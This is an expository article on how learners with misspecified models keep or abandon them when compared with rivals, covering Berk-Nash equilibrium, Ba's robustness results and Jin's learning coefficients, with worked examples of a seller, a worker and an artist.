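# When a wrong model survives comparison with its rivals: how learners keep or abandon misspecified models

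## What it means to hold a wrong model while considering a rival

Misspecified learning is the study of people who learn from experience using a model of the world that excludes the truth. The subject began in statistics, where Robert Berk asked in the 1960s what happens to Bayesian beliefs when every hypothesis under consideration is false. Economists took it up because many ordinary errors have this form. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) describe a consumer who treats a curved price schedule as a straight line, and an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. A very bad performance is usually followed by a better one whatever the instructor does, but he ignores this regression to the mean and credits his criticism with the improvement. Such people keep learning, but data can only move their beliefs among the possibilities they allowed at the start.

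Most of the theory also assumes, less plausibly, that the learner never doubts her model. In a survey chapter, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, the same economists, Esponda and Pouzo (2026), state that the agents it covers "do not entertain the possibility that their model is wrong". This assumption fits a bias that people fail to notice in themselves, but it fits scientists poorly, because they compare theories and sometimes drop one for another, as in Thomas Kuhn's changes of paradigm. Voters and managers do the same more loosely. The assumption also means that a wrong model survives because the theory rules out abandoning it.

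The economist Cuimin Ba proved in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) that when people can compare models and switch, some wrong models can still survive against any rival, including the correct one, even with an infinite amount of data. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2026 as "Robust Misspecified Models", and most of the vocabulary below comes from it.

### Models, parameters and priors

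A model here is a set of possible data-generating processes, one for each value of its parameters, with a prior over those values. Each process specifies the probability of every outcome after every action. The prior is the learner's belief about the parameters before she sees any data.

Suppose a learner thinks a coin's probability of heads is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and gives each value a prior probability of one quarter. If the coin is fair, her model is misspecified, or wrong, because none of its parameter values gives the true distribution. If she added 0.5 to the list, the model would be correctly specified, although she would still have to find out which of the five values is right. The true model contains only 0.5.

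The definition is stricter when the learner chooses among actions, because a single parameter value must then get the outcomes right for every action. Esponda and Pouzo use the example of a seller who can charge a price of 2 or 10. She believes that average sales equal an intercept minus a slope times the price, with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. Her model can match either figure separately, since an intercept of 40 with a slope of 3 gives 34 at the low price, and an intercept of 37 with a slope of 3.5 gives 2 at the high price. To match both, she would need an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, which she has ruled out.

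When sales figures arrive, the seller uses Bayes' rule to revise her belief about the intercept and the slope. If she gave up the straight line, or the range she allows for its slope, she would be changing models rather than learning within one. Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, emphasizes this distinction. A single-model learner only learns within her model.

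### Where belief goes when every hypothesis is false

Some false parameter values are less false than others. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average log-likelihood per observation that a distribution loses against the true one. For a fair coin and the value 0.6 it is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

The value 0.3 loses 0.087 per flip, 0.25 loses 0.144 and 0.9 loses 0.511. Only the true distribution loses nothing. These losses are small, but they add up over many flips, and adding log-likelihoods means multiplying likelihoods. After a hundred flips with fifty heads, a learner who began with equal belief in 0.6 and 0.3 favors 0.6 by about 790 to 1.

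Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then under some technical conditions belief concentrates on the parameter values with the smallest KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for models that a finite list of parameters can't describe. The smallest divergence is zero if the model is correct, so the learner finds the truth, but if the model is wrong she finds only the closest distribution it contains. The learner with four values for her coin approaches certainty that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time as she keeps flipping it, even though the coin is fair.

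The learner's belief may never settle. Berk gave an example of this, which Esponda and Pouzo work through for a fair coin and a model that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally badly. Each tail multiplies the odds for 0.25 by three, and each head divides them by three, so ten more tails than heads turns even odds into about 59,000 to 1. But the surplus of tails over heads is a random walk, which gets arbitrarily large in both directions and returns to zero infinitely often. Whatever her prior, the learner is almost sure of 0.25 for a while, then almost sure of 0.75, and so on forever.

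### When actions produce the data

The person with the coin only watches. The seller's price, by contrast, decides which sales figures she gets to see.

Suppose she charges 2 for a long time and sells 34 units on average. Within her range, only an intercept of 40 with a slope of 3 fits this exactly. That pair predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for revenue of 100 instead of her current 68, so she raises the price to 10. There she sells 2 units on average. The pairs that fit this predict sales of 26.8 to 30 at the low price, worth at least 53 against the 20 she now earns, so she lowers the price again, and neither price can last. As Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) recount in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Nyarko pointed out in 1991 that wrong models can lead to cycles when the learner's own actions produce the data.

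So the best-fitting parameter now depends on what she does, which depends on what she believes. Economists use two equilibrium concepts to describe where this feedback loop can settle, and the difference between them matters a great deal once she considers a rival model.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the learner's action is best given her belief, and the belief's predictions are exactly right for that action, though they may be wrong for others. If she mixes several actions, the predictions must be right for each one she uses. A learner with a correct model can also be in such an equilibrium if she never tries the action that would correct her belief.

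The seller as described has no self-confirming equilibrium, but she has one if her model allows intercepts up to 41. The model is still wrong, because it excludes the true combination of an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4. She can now believe that the intercept is 41 and the slope is 3.5. This belief correctly predicts sales of 34 at the low price, but it predicts 6 at the high price, where the truth is 2. She expects to earn 68 at the low price and 60 at the high price, so she stays at the low price, and the sales she observes there never contradict her belief. Her mistake is harmless because the low price really is better, but in other self-confirming equilibria the learner forgoes a better action because she is wrong about what it would bring.

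Esponda and Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium requires less. The action must be optimal given a belief in the parameters that best fit the data it generates, even if none fits exactly. Under her original range, the seller's only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 10 in one period out of 36 and 2 in all the others. At those frequencies, the best fit is an intercept of 40 with a slope of 3⅓. It predicts sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high price. Both prices would then bring in revenue of 66.7, so she is willing to alternate between them. The true sales are 34 and 2, so her predictions are wrong at both prices, including the low one, where she observes sales in almost every period.

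Every self-confirming equilibrium is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because an exact fit is always a best fit. Berk–Nash equilibrium, the weaker concept, is the relevant one for a learner with a single model. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that if a learner settles on one action, that action must be best against every belief over the parameters that tie for best fit, not just one such belief, because her belief can keep shifting among the tied values, as it does with the coin.

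A learner may be unable to stay at an equilibrium of either kind. *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (Ba, 2025) gives an example in which a learner chooses action 1 or action 3 and earns the absolute value of an outcome. The outcome is normally distributed with mean 1 whichever action she chooses, but she believes that its mean is a parameter minus her action, and that the parameter is 1, 2 or 3. Action 1 with a belief in the value 2 is self-confirming, because the predicted mean then equals the true mean. But at that belief she is indifferent between the actions, because action 3 has a predicted mean of −1 and so the same expected payoff. While she plays action 1, the parameter values 1 and 3 predict means of 0 and 2, which are equally far from the true mean, so the odds between them follow a random walk. Whenever she considers 1 more likely than 3, action 3 looks strictly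 better and she switches to it, which happens infinitely often with probability one.

Ba excludes such cases with a condition called p-absorbing. An equilibrium is p-absorbing if, for some prior, a single-model learner has a positive probability of eventually playing only the equilibrium's actions.

### The switching rule

Ba's learner uses one model at a time and can switch to a rival. In the basic version, there is only one rival. She has a prior over each model's parameters but not over the two models themselves, so she does not average their predictions as a full Bayesian would. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) had participants estimate the value of a company without knowing which of two models determined it. When the models were complex, participants ignored that uncertainty altogether.

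At the start she adopts one of the models and acts on it. Every later period runs as follows.

1. She computes the Bayes factor: the likelihood of all the data so far under the rival, divided by their likelihood under her current model. Each likelihood is an average over that model's parameter values, with the prior as weights.
2. If the Bayes factor exceeds a fixed number α, the switching threshold, she changes to the rival. The threshold is above 1, so a slightly better fit is not enough.
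3. If she has changed already, she keeps computing the same ratio, with the original rival still on top, and returns to her first model only when the ratio falls below 1/α. Anywhere between 1/α and α she stays with whatever she is using.
4. She updates her beliefs about the parameters of both models by Bayes' rule.
5. She takes the action that is best according to the model she is now using. The other model has no influence on this choice. Then she observes the outcome and collects her payoff.

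The learner judges both models on the same data, but she used her current model to choose the actions that produced those data. That model may never lead her to take an action that would expose its errors.

Suppose the learner in the coin example starts with the four values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, equally weighted, and the rival is the true model. The Bayes factor in favour of the rival is about 11 after fifty flips with twenty-five heads, and about 31 after a hundred flips with fifty heads. Nearly a factor of four in each figure comes from the prior rather than from how well 0.6 fits, because she spread her belief over four values and only one of them predicts at all well. The Bayes factor therefore penalises a model for containing many possibilities, and the penalty does not fade as data accumulate.

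Whether 31 is enough depends on the threshold α. In *Bayes Factors* (1995), Kass and Raftery classify a factor between 3 and 20 as positive evidence, one between 20 and 150 as strong, and anything higher as very strong (StatLect, *Jeffreys scale*). Ba takes 20 from their work as a benchmark for α. With α at 20, the learner still holds her wrong model after fifty flips but has dropped it by the hundredth. She would return to it only if the ratio later fell below 0.05.

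A threshold above 1 seems a fair description of people. Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025), in *Sticky Models*, gradually revealed data on predictive variables to subjects and found that the models they formed early, from partial data, strongly influenced the ones they ended with. This is evidence that people are reluctant to switch models, but not that the threshold has any particular value or that people compute anything like a Bayes factor.

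The seller example shows why the two equilibrium concepts give different results here. (Ba assumes finitely many parameter values, so the seller's ranges become fine grids.) Suppose the rival is the true model and sales vary around their average with a variance of one. In the Berk–Nash mixture, the seller's own model loses about 0.52 in log-likelihood per period against the true one, so the logarithm of the Bayes factor rises by that much on average. At this rate, the Bayes factor reaches a threshold of 20, whose logarithm is 3.0, in about six periods, and a threshold of one million, whose logarithm is 13.8, in about 27. In the self-confirming equilibrium, both models predict the same sales at the price she charges. Once her belief has settled on parameters that fit, the Bayes factor levels off, and if it levels off below α, she has no reason to switch models.

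### Persisting, and persisting against everything

A model persists against a rival if, with positive probability, the switcher eventually uses the model forever. She may switch between the two many times before that.

"With positive probability" is a weak phrase and deserves its literal reading. A model that lasts in one run out of a thousand persists, and so does one that lasts in every run. A proof that some bias persists is therefore no forecast that most people who start with it will keep it. The negative verdict is much stronger. If a model fails to persist, then with probability one the learner returns to the rival infinitely often, and no lucky run of data can prevent it. (She need not settle on the rival either; endless alternation is possible.)

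Whether a wrong model persists also depends on the priors. They enter the Bayes factor directly, as the coin example showed, and they influence the learner's early actions, which affect the data she later uses to compare the models.

The discussion so far assumes one given rival, but an outside observer seldom knows which alternatives a person will think of. Ba therefore defines two kinds of robustness. A model is globally robust at a given prior if it persists against every rival, whatever prior the rival carries. These rivals include the true model and models with any finite number of parameter values. Ba regards this as the right standard for people who can come up with radically different ideas, for instance in a culture that rewards innovation.

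Whether a model is globally robust depends partly on how the learner compares models. The Bayes factor averages a model's fit over its prior, which penalizes spread-out priors. If the learner instead scored each model by its single best-fitting parameter value, a rival could include many more values without penalty, and one of them would always fit the noise in the data. Ba shows that when outcomes vary continuously, no model, including the true one, is globally robust under that rule, however high the threshold.

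A model is locally robust if it persists against every rival whose predictions and prior lie within some small distance of its own. To measure the distance between two models, Ba finds how far each process in either model is from the closest process in the other, then takes the largest of these distances. A coin model with the values 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.01 away from one with 0.26 and 0.74. It is 0.25 away from a model that keeps both values and adds 0.5, because 0.5 is 0.25 from the nearest original value. The standard suits a cautious learner who makes small changes to her model and never replaces it entirely. If her model is wrong, every rival close enough to it is also wrong, so a test of local robustness never compares her model with the true one.

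## A worker who only observes: models compared on data she cannot influence

A learner is least able to keep a wrong model when her actions don't affect what she observes. Ba illustrates this with a worker who performs the same task every period and sees whether it succeeds. She has no choices to make, so she sees the same data whichever model she uses. The true success rate is 0.5. In her model, the rate is 0.5 if her luck is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and her luck never changes.

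### A model that allows only bad luck

In the first case, a more pessimistic worker has a model that allows only 0.3, and its rival is the true model. Each success multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of the truth by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Successes and failures are equally common, so the logarithm of the Bayes factor rises by about 0.087 per observation on average, the same as the loss for 0.3 in the fair coin example. With α at 20, whose logarithm is 3.0, she changes models after about 34 observations on average. The exact average is somewhat higher, though no more than about 40, because the success that takes the Bayes factor past 20 usually overshoots it. Individual runs vary a good deal, and six successes in a row at the start would be enough to make her switch.

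As with the seller, a higher threshold only delays the switch, and the Bayes factor passes even a threshold of one million after roughly 160 observations. It keeps growing after that, so she ends up using the true model permanently. She would eventually abandon any wrong model of data like these, because even with its best parameter value, it predicts each observation worse on average than the true model does.

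She can come to reject 0.3 without ever considering the true value. Suppose the only rival model she considers predicts 0.31. Its KL divergence from the truth is 0.078 per observation, compared with 0.087 for her own model, and this difference is enough to bring the Bayes factor to 20 after about 330 observations. The value 0.31 is a mixture that puts 95 per cent of the weight on her own prediction and 5 per cent on the true one. Ba points out that such a mixture always has a lower KL divergence than the wrong prediction it starts from, however small the weight on the true one. So for someone who only observes, a wrong model isn't even locally robust.

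### How a correct model can lose

The worker who allows for both kinds of luck has a correctly specified model, and one might expect it to be safe. Let g be her prior probability of good luck. After S successes and F failures, the Bayes factor in favour of the true model is

1 / (g + (1 − g) × 0.6^S × 1.4^F).

The product 0.6^S × 1.4^F is the likelihood of bad luck relative to good luck. It tends to zero as evidence accumulates, so the Bayes factor tends to 1/g without ever exceeding it. If g is at least 1/α, she keeps her model whatever the data. If g is smaller, the Bayes factor settles above α, and she abandons her model with probability one. At α = 20, the threshold is a prior of 5 per cent.

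If the worker's prior on good luck is 50 per cent, her Bayes factor never exceeds 2, which is far below the threshold for switching models. With a prior of 4 per cent, it tends to 25, and she switches after fifty-odd observations on average. With a prior of 1 per cent, it tends to 100, and she switches after about forty.

In this comparison the Bayes factor also equals the worker's current belief in good luck divided by her prior belief in it. A worker whose prior belief was 4 per cent therefore switches when her belief in the true rate passes 80 per cent. She drops her own model even though she has by then used it to learn most of what there is to learn.

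The loss is harmless here, because she moves from a model that contains the truth to one that contains nothing else. A wrong rival could not displace her model permanently: against a rival that allows only 0.4, say, the Bayes factor tends to zero, and she would return even if an odd run of results had once made her switch. (When actions produce the data, Ba finds a similar 1/α condition, but there the rival that takes over can be wrong.)

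### Why spread-out priors are costly

The cost comes from the time it takes to learn. One can compute the Bayes factor period by period, as a running product of forecasts. In each period the worker multiplies it by the probability that the rival gave to the outcome she has just seen, divided by the probability that her own model gave to it, using the beliefs she held beforehand. With a prior of 4 per cent on good luck, her first forecast of success is

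0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.308,

while the true model's forecast is 0.5 from the first day. Her forecasts improve until the two are almost the same, and the Bayes factor stops growing. But the early forecasts remain in the product, which is why the penalty never fades. Their total cost is ln 25, or about 3.2 units of log-likelihood.

For a model with n equally weighted parameter values, one of them right, the same calculation gives a limit of n. At α = 20, a correct model survives against the true model if it has twenty such values but not if it has twenty-one. A penalty of 20 is quite mild by the standards of applied statistics, where models commonly have hundreds of possible values, so most such models would fail at α = 20 if somebody proposed the exact truth as a rival.

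That test is demanding because a rival that contains only the true rate starts with all its prior weight there. A nearby rival gives the true rate about as much weight as the original model does. Suppose the worker with a 4 per cent prior on 0.5 considers a model that allows 0.5 and 0.31, with a prior of 5 per cent on 0.5. Both models end up predicting 0.5, and the Bayes factor tends to 0.05/0.04, or 1.25, far below the threshold of 20. Ba concludes that her two-value model is locally robust at every prior that gives both values some weight, but globally robust only at priors of 1/α or more on the true rate.

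Ba notes that if the worker weighted each parameter value by her latest belief rather than by her prior, the penalty would fade as she learned. The penalty would be far harsher if she scored each model by its worst-fitting value. The two-value model would then get the same score as the model that allows only 0.3, and she would abandon it after about 34 observations even if she had been 99 per cent sure of good luck. Ba proves that under this rule a globally robust model must have a single parameter value, and for a worker who only observes, only the true model qualifies.

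### How often chance drives out the truth

So far the true model has been the challenger. A worker who starts with the true model can also abandon it by mistake, if a run of failures makes a wrong rival seem better. Suppose the rival allows only a 0.3 probability of success. The Bayes factor in the rival's favour starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 0.6 while each failure multiplies it by 1.4. Both outcomes have probability one half, so the multiplier is 1 on average, and the expected next value of the Bayes factor always equals its current value. This makes it a martingale, of which the standard example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

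Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has a chance of at most 1/α of ever reaching α in a fair game. Suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as he has α or more. Because the game is fair, his expected wealth at any date is still 1. If P is the probability that he has stopped by then, the runs in which he has stopped contribute at least α × P to that expectation, and the other runs contribute at least 0, so P is at most 1/α. This holds at every date, so it also bounds the chance that he ever reaches α. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for one fixed date, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's result as an extension of it to all dates at once.

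The probability that the worker ever leaves the true model for a given rival is therefore at most 1/α, or 5 per cent at a threshold of 20. This bound holds even if she checks the Bayes factor after every observation, forever. It also holds if the rival has many parameter values. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) contains a proof that a Bayes factor averaged over a prior is still a martingale when the model in the denominator is the true distribution. But the bound applies to one rival at a time, and Ba finds that even the true model may fail to persist when the number of rivals is unlimited.

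The exact probability is usually a little below 1/α. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) work out the gap in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*. In this example, all of it comes from overshoot. A failure takes the Bayes factor past 20, to a value between 20 and 20 × 1.4 = 28. On runs that never reach 20, the Bayes factor shrinks to zero. The average of 1 must then come entirely from the runs that cross, so their probability is between 1/28 and 1/20, or between 3.6 and 5 per cent.

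A worker who has adopted the wrong 0.3 model returns to the true one when the Bayes factor falls below 1/20. The factor's logarithm has to drop by at least 6.0, and it falls by an average of 0.087 per observation, so the return takes between 69 and 78 observations on average. A worker who only observes is therefore unlikely to leave the true model for a wrong rival, and if she does, the switch is temporary.

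Ville's inequality also shows why the worker with two kinds of luck can keep her model against any rival, not just the truth. Her model's likelihood is always at least g times that of the true distribution. A rival can therefore push the Bayes factor past α only if its likelihood is more than α × g times that of the true distribution, and the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/(α × g). With even odds on her luck, g is 1/2, so when α is 20 the bound is 10 per cent. Whenever g is above 1/α, the bound is below 1 and she has a positive chance of never switching.

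### When no parameter value has positive probability

All this assumes a finite list of parameter values, but many models have a continuum of them. Suppose the worker thinks her success rate could be anything between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. She then gives positive probability to every interval around 0.5 but zero probability to 0.5 itself, so the 1/α condition, read literally, fails at every threshold.

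The Bayes factor confirms this, though slowly. If exactly half of her t attempts succeed, the Bayes factor in favour of the true model is about 0.8 × √t. It reaches 8 after a hundred attempts, 20 after about 630, and 80 after ten thousand. It keeps rising because a continuum of values always leaves a finer distinction to learn, whereas with finitely many values it would have levelled off.

Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, compares two such models when both are correct. Prior tightness is then zero for both, so it can't separate them. Jin instead separates them by how many of each model's parameter values come close to fitting.

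Near a parameter value that fits the data perfectly, the values with a KL divergence of at most ε occupy some volume of the parameter space. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to a power of ε, and the exponent is the local learning coefficient. If the coefficient is small, many nearby values fit almost perfectly. For the success rate, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from 0.5, so the rates within ε form an interval whose width is proportional to √ε, and the coefficient is 1/2.

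The local learning coefficient determines how fast a model's average likelihood falls relative to the truth's. After t observations, a parameter value with KL divergence K has lost about t × K in log-likelihood, so only values with K below roughly 1/t still contribute much to the average. These values occupy a volume of about t^(−λ), where λ is the smallest local learning coefficient among the values that fit perfectly. The average likelihood, relative to the truth's, falls at the same rate.

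### A stalled career

Jin's main example is a worker whose career has stalled. Each period she sees two measures of her performance. Both in fact average zero, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. She explains them by her ability q and her circumstances c (her managers, her team, how well the job suits her), both between 0 and 1. Her circumstances must exceed a known level d, also between 0 and 1, before her ability produces anything. She believes that the first measure is output, with average q(c − d), and that the second is output net of circumstances, with average q(q − c).

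Two explanations fit her record exactly. Her ability may be zero, which makes both averages zero whatever her circumstances. Or she may have ability that her circumstances cancel out, which requires both q and c to equal d. Jin calls these explanations self-blame and circumstance-blame.

For any pair of values, the KL divergence is

½ × q² × [(c − d)² + (q − c)²].

Near zero ability, the expression in brackets hardly changes with q, so the divergence is proportional to q². The pairs that nearly fit form a strip along the line q = 0 with a width proportional to √ε, so the local learning coefficient is 1/2. Near the point where q and c both equal d, q² hardly changes, and the divergence grows with the square of the distance from that point in every direction. The pairs that nearly fit form a small disc with a radius proportional to √ε and an area proportional to ε, so the coefficient is 1.

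Suppose we now split the explanations into two models. The low-ability model allows abilities up to some level below d, and the high-ability model allows only abilities above that level. Both are correct, since each contains an exact fit. Relative to the truth, the low-ability model's likelihood falls like t^(−1/2) and the high-ability model's like t^(−1). The Bayes factor in favour of low ability therefore grows roughly as √t, so a hundred times as many observations make it about ten times as large, apart from logarithmic terms.

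Jin proves that when two correct models have different learning coefficients, the one with the smaller coefficient persists and the other does not. The worker ends up using the low-ability model with probability one, whichever model she starts with and however high her threshold. Her priors don't matter either, provided they are smooth and positive everywhere, because they only multiply the Bayes factor by a constant, which √t eventually outgrows. If she had kept both explanations in a single model and never considered switching, her belief would have moved to low ability at the same rate.

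"Eventually" may mean a long time. Suppose d is 0.5, the models are divided at an ability of 0.25, and each has a uniform prior. If both sample averages are exactly zero, the Bayes factor is about 0.29 × √t for large t and reaches 20 after nearly 5,000 observations. A worker who receives one appraisal a week would need nearly a century to collect that many. Her priors and threshold don't affect where she ends up, but they could easily determine which model she uses during her working life.

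Jin shows that the simpler explanation does not always win. In the original example, the worker settles on the low-ability model, which needs one coincidence, over the high-ability model, which blames circumstances and needs two. He then changes the example so that the two averages are q(c − d)^k and q(q − c)^k, where a larger k makes performance less sensitive to small departures from d. The coefficient for the high-ability model becomes 1/k, and the one for the low-ability model stays at 1/2. From k = 3 upwards the worker settles on the high-ability model, because its two coincidences need to hold only roughly. At k = 2 the coefficients are equal and the theorem does not determine the outcome. Priors and the threshold can matter again in such ties. If two models differ only in their priors and have a single best-fitting value, the Bayes factor tends to the ratio of their prior densities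 at that value, much as in Ba's example.

No model in Jin's class is globally robust, because for any model he can construct a correct rival with a smaller coefficient. He does this by making almost all of the rival's parameter values predict nearly the true distribution. His class excludes the true model itself, which has only one parameter value and so leaves nothing to learn. Wrong models do no better with a continuum of parameter values than with a finite list. Against a correct rival, the logarithm of the Bayes factor still grows in proportion to the number of observations, and wrong models never persist.

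The winning model may be wrong about the worker. Suppose she has high ability, but her circumstances cancel it out. In the original example she still settles on the low-ability model, because both models fit her record perfectly and the low-ability one contains more near misses. The two models predict different performance in a job where her circumstances were better, which matters a great deal if she can move. Jin's persistence result covers only workers who can't move, since he proves it for data that do not depend on the learner's actions.

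## An artist who misjudges his talent: why overconfidence can last and underconfidence often cannot

The workers in the last section could not influence what they observed, and they eventually abandoned any wrong model that faced a correct rival. Wrong models are more likely to survive when the learner's own choices produce the data. Ba introduces this idea with an artist who misjudges his talent.

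In each period the artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2, which costs him a(a + 0.5). His average sales are (a + talent) × demand. His true talent is 1 and the true demand is 2. He knows the sales formula but is certain of a wrong value for his talent, so he can learn only about demand. Ba defends this assumption with psychological evidence that people revise their view of themselves more slowly than their view of the outside world.

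| Effort | Cost | True average sales | True average profit | Demand that explains these sales if talent is 2 | Demand that explains them if talent is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

The best effort is 1, and the artist needs only a rough idea of demand to find it. Each extra unit of effort raises sales by the level of demand, and the first unit costs 1.5 while the second costs 3.5. He therefore chooses effort 0 if he thinks demand is below 1.5, 1 if he thinks it is between 1.5 and 3.5, and 2 if he thinks it is higher. His opinion of his talent affects his effort only by changing what he infers about demand.

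### The overconfident artist

Suppose he believes that his talent is 2 and starts with the correct estimate of demand. He chooses effort 1, expects average sales of (1 + 2) × 2 = 6, and sells 4. Since he doesn't doubt his talent, he blames the market and lowers his estimate of demand to 1.33. At that level, even the first unit of effort would lose money, so he cuts his effort to 0. He now expects to sell 2.67 but sells 2, and he lowers his estimate of demand to 1.

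There it stops, because his prediction is now exactly right:

(0 + 2) × 1 = (0 + 1) × 2 = 2.

He thinks that effort 1 would bring in sales of 3 and a profit of 1.5, which is less than the 2 he is earning. It would actually bring in sales of 4 and a profit of 2.5. He forgoes half a unit of profit in every period, and he never sees sales that would lead him to suspect it.

Disappointing sales lead the artist to work less, which makes his estimate of the market worse because his talent matters more to his predictions at lower effort. At effort 2, he multiplies demand by 4 when the correct multiplier is 3, so he underestimates demand by a quarter. At effort 0, he multiplies it by 2 when the correct multiplier is 1, so he underestimates it by half.

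The result is a self-confirming equilibrium. As in the seller's case, the true model then predicts no better than the artist's own, so he can keep his model indefinitely.

### The underconfident artist

Now suppose he believes that his talent is 0. At effort 1 he sells 4, which he can explain only by a demand of 4, so he raises his effort to 2. There he sells 6, which implies a demand of 3, too low to justify a second unit of effort that costs 3.5. He returns to effort 1, where he again sells 4, although a demand of 3 predicts sales of only 3. He can't settle at effort 0 either, because an artist with no talent who makes no effort should sell nothing on average, whatever the demand.

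No single value of demand fits his sales at both effort levels. Because he remembers all his past sales, his estimate settles near 3.5 instead of continuing to swing between 3 and 4. At 3.5 he is indifferent between the two efforts, so small changes in his belief decide which he chooses.

Ba leaves the size of the random variation in sales open, but one can calculate how badly this model does if the variation is normal with a variance of one and 3.5 is among the demand values he considers. At a demand of 3.5, he expects to sell 3.5 at effort 1, which is 0.5 too low, and 7 at effort 2, which is 1 too high. An error of a given size also moves his estimate of demand twice as much at effort 2, because demand counts double in sales at that effort. One period at effort 2 therefore lowers his estimate as much as four periods at effort 1 raise it, and he ends up choosing effort 1 about 80 per cent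 of the time.

With a variance of one, the log-likelihood that a prediction loses to the truth is half its squared error. That is 0.125 at effort 1 and 0.5 at effort 2, for an average of

0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 per period.

At this rate, the Bayes factor in favour of the true model reaches 20 in about 15 periods and one million in about 69. If the artist considered only demands of 3 and 4, he would still choose the two efforts in the same proportions, but the natural log of the Bayes factor would grow by 0.4 per period, twice as fast.

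The underconfident artist earns more, averaging 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 per period, while the overconfident one averages 2. The overconfident artist's model still survives because it correctly predicts the results of the one thing he does, whereas the underconfident artist's model fails because its predictions are wrong.

### What a model needs in order to survive

Ba's main theorem turns this contrast into a general rule. For any switching threshold above 1, the following three statements are equivalent:

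- The model is locally robust at some prior.
- The model is globally robust at some prior.
- The model has a p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium.

(The priors in question give every parameter value of the model some weight.)

A model that can't survive against the truth also fails against at least one of its close neighbours, so it isn't locally robust, even though local robustness requires surviving only against those neighbours. The threshold does not appear in the third statement, so a model that lacks such an equilibrium won't survive, however reluctant the learner is to switch.

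The overconfident artist's model has a p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium. At an inferred demand of 1, he expects a profit of 2 from effort 0, 1.5 from effort 1 and −1 from effort 2. Effort 0 is strictly best, so he keeps choosing it even if his belief changes slightly, and Ba proves that any self-confirming equilibrium in which the chosen action is strictly best is p-absorbing. The underconfident artist's model has no self-confirming equilibrium. Whatever his prior, there is a model arbitrarily close to his own that will lead him to switch away from his own infinitely often.

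To prove that a locally robust model must have such an equilibrium, Ba constructs a neighbour that beats any model without one. The neighbour has the same parameter values and prior as the original model. For every parameter value and action, its prediction is a mixture of 99 per cent the original model's prediction and 1 per cent the truth. The same construction turned the worker's 0.3 into 0.31. Because the logarithm is concave, the mixture recovers at least 1 per cent of the log-likelihood that the original prediction loses. For the underconfident artist this is at least 0.002 per period, which is enough to bring the Bayes factor to 20 within about 1,500 periods. If the weight on the truth is smaller than 1 per cent, the neighbour is closer to the original model and the Bayes factor grows more slowly, but it still reaches 20.

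The original model can therefore survive against this neighbour only if the learner eventually takes only actions whose outcomes it predicts exactly, under every parameter value to which she still gives non-negligible probability. She chooses these actions because they are best given her belief, so they form a self-confirming equilibrium. After her last switch, she behaves as a single-model learner with the same belief would, so the equilibrium is also p-absorbing.

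The other half of the proof shows that a model with such an equilibrium can survive against any rival. It extends the argument from Ville's inequality used for the worker with two kinds of luck. The inequality still holds when the learner chooses her actions, because the true distribution generates the outcome whatever she chooses.

Suppose a learner switches models only when the Bayes factor exceeds 20, and her prior puts at least 96 per cent of its weight on parameter values that are exactly right about the equilibrium actions. If she plays only those actions and the rival's likelihood never exceeds 19 times that of the true distribution, the Bayes factor is at most 19/0.96, or about 19.8, so she never switches. The chance that the rival's likelihood ever exceeds that limit is at most 1/19.

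It remains to show that both things can happen in the same run. They can if she has a probability above 1/19 of playing only equilibrium actions forever. Ba proves that a suitable prior makes this probability as close to 1 as one likes. The argument starts with a single-model learner who settles at the equilibrium. Late in such a run she is very likely to stay there, so her belief at that point can serve as another learner's prior. The same argument works for a threshold barely above 1, with a prior that makes the learner still more likely to stay.

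The theorem guarantees that a model survives at at least one prior, and Ba gives an example of a model that fails at another. In each period, a man chooses between two tasks, each of which actually succeeds half the time. In his model, the first task succeeds with probability 0.5 if his luck is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and the second succeeds with probability 0.4 either way. Choosing the first task while believing his luck is good is a strict self-confirming equilibrium. But he starts with even odds on his luck and a threshold of only 1.1, and the rival model is the true one.

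If his first attempt succeeds, the Bayes factor rises to 1.25 and he switches to the true model. If it fails, he thinks bad luck is more likely and moves to the second task, which teaches him nothing about his luck. His model predicts a 0.4 chance of success there, but the true chance is 0.5, so he eventually abandons the model. He might later return to it, but only after a run of failures that would also convince him his luck is bad and send him back to the second task. He would need successes to reach the equilibrium, but those same successes make him give up the model. The model would survive if his prior were concentrated tightly enough around good luck.

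### From one artist to self-perception in general

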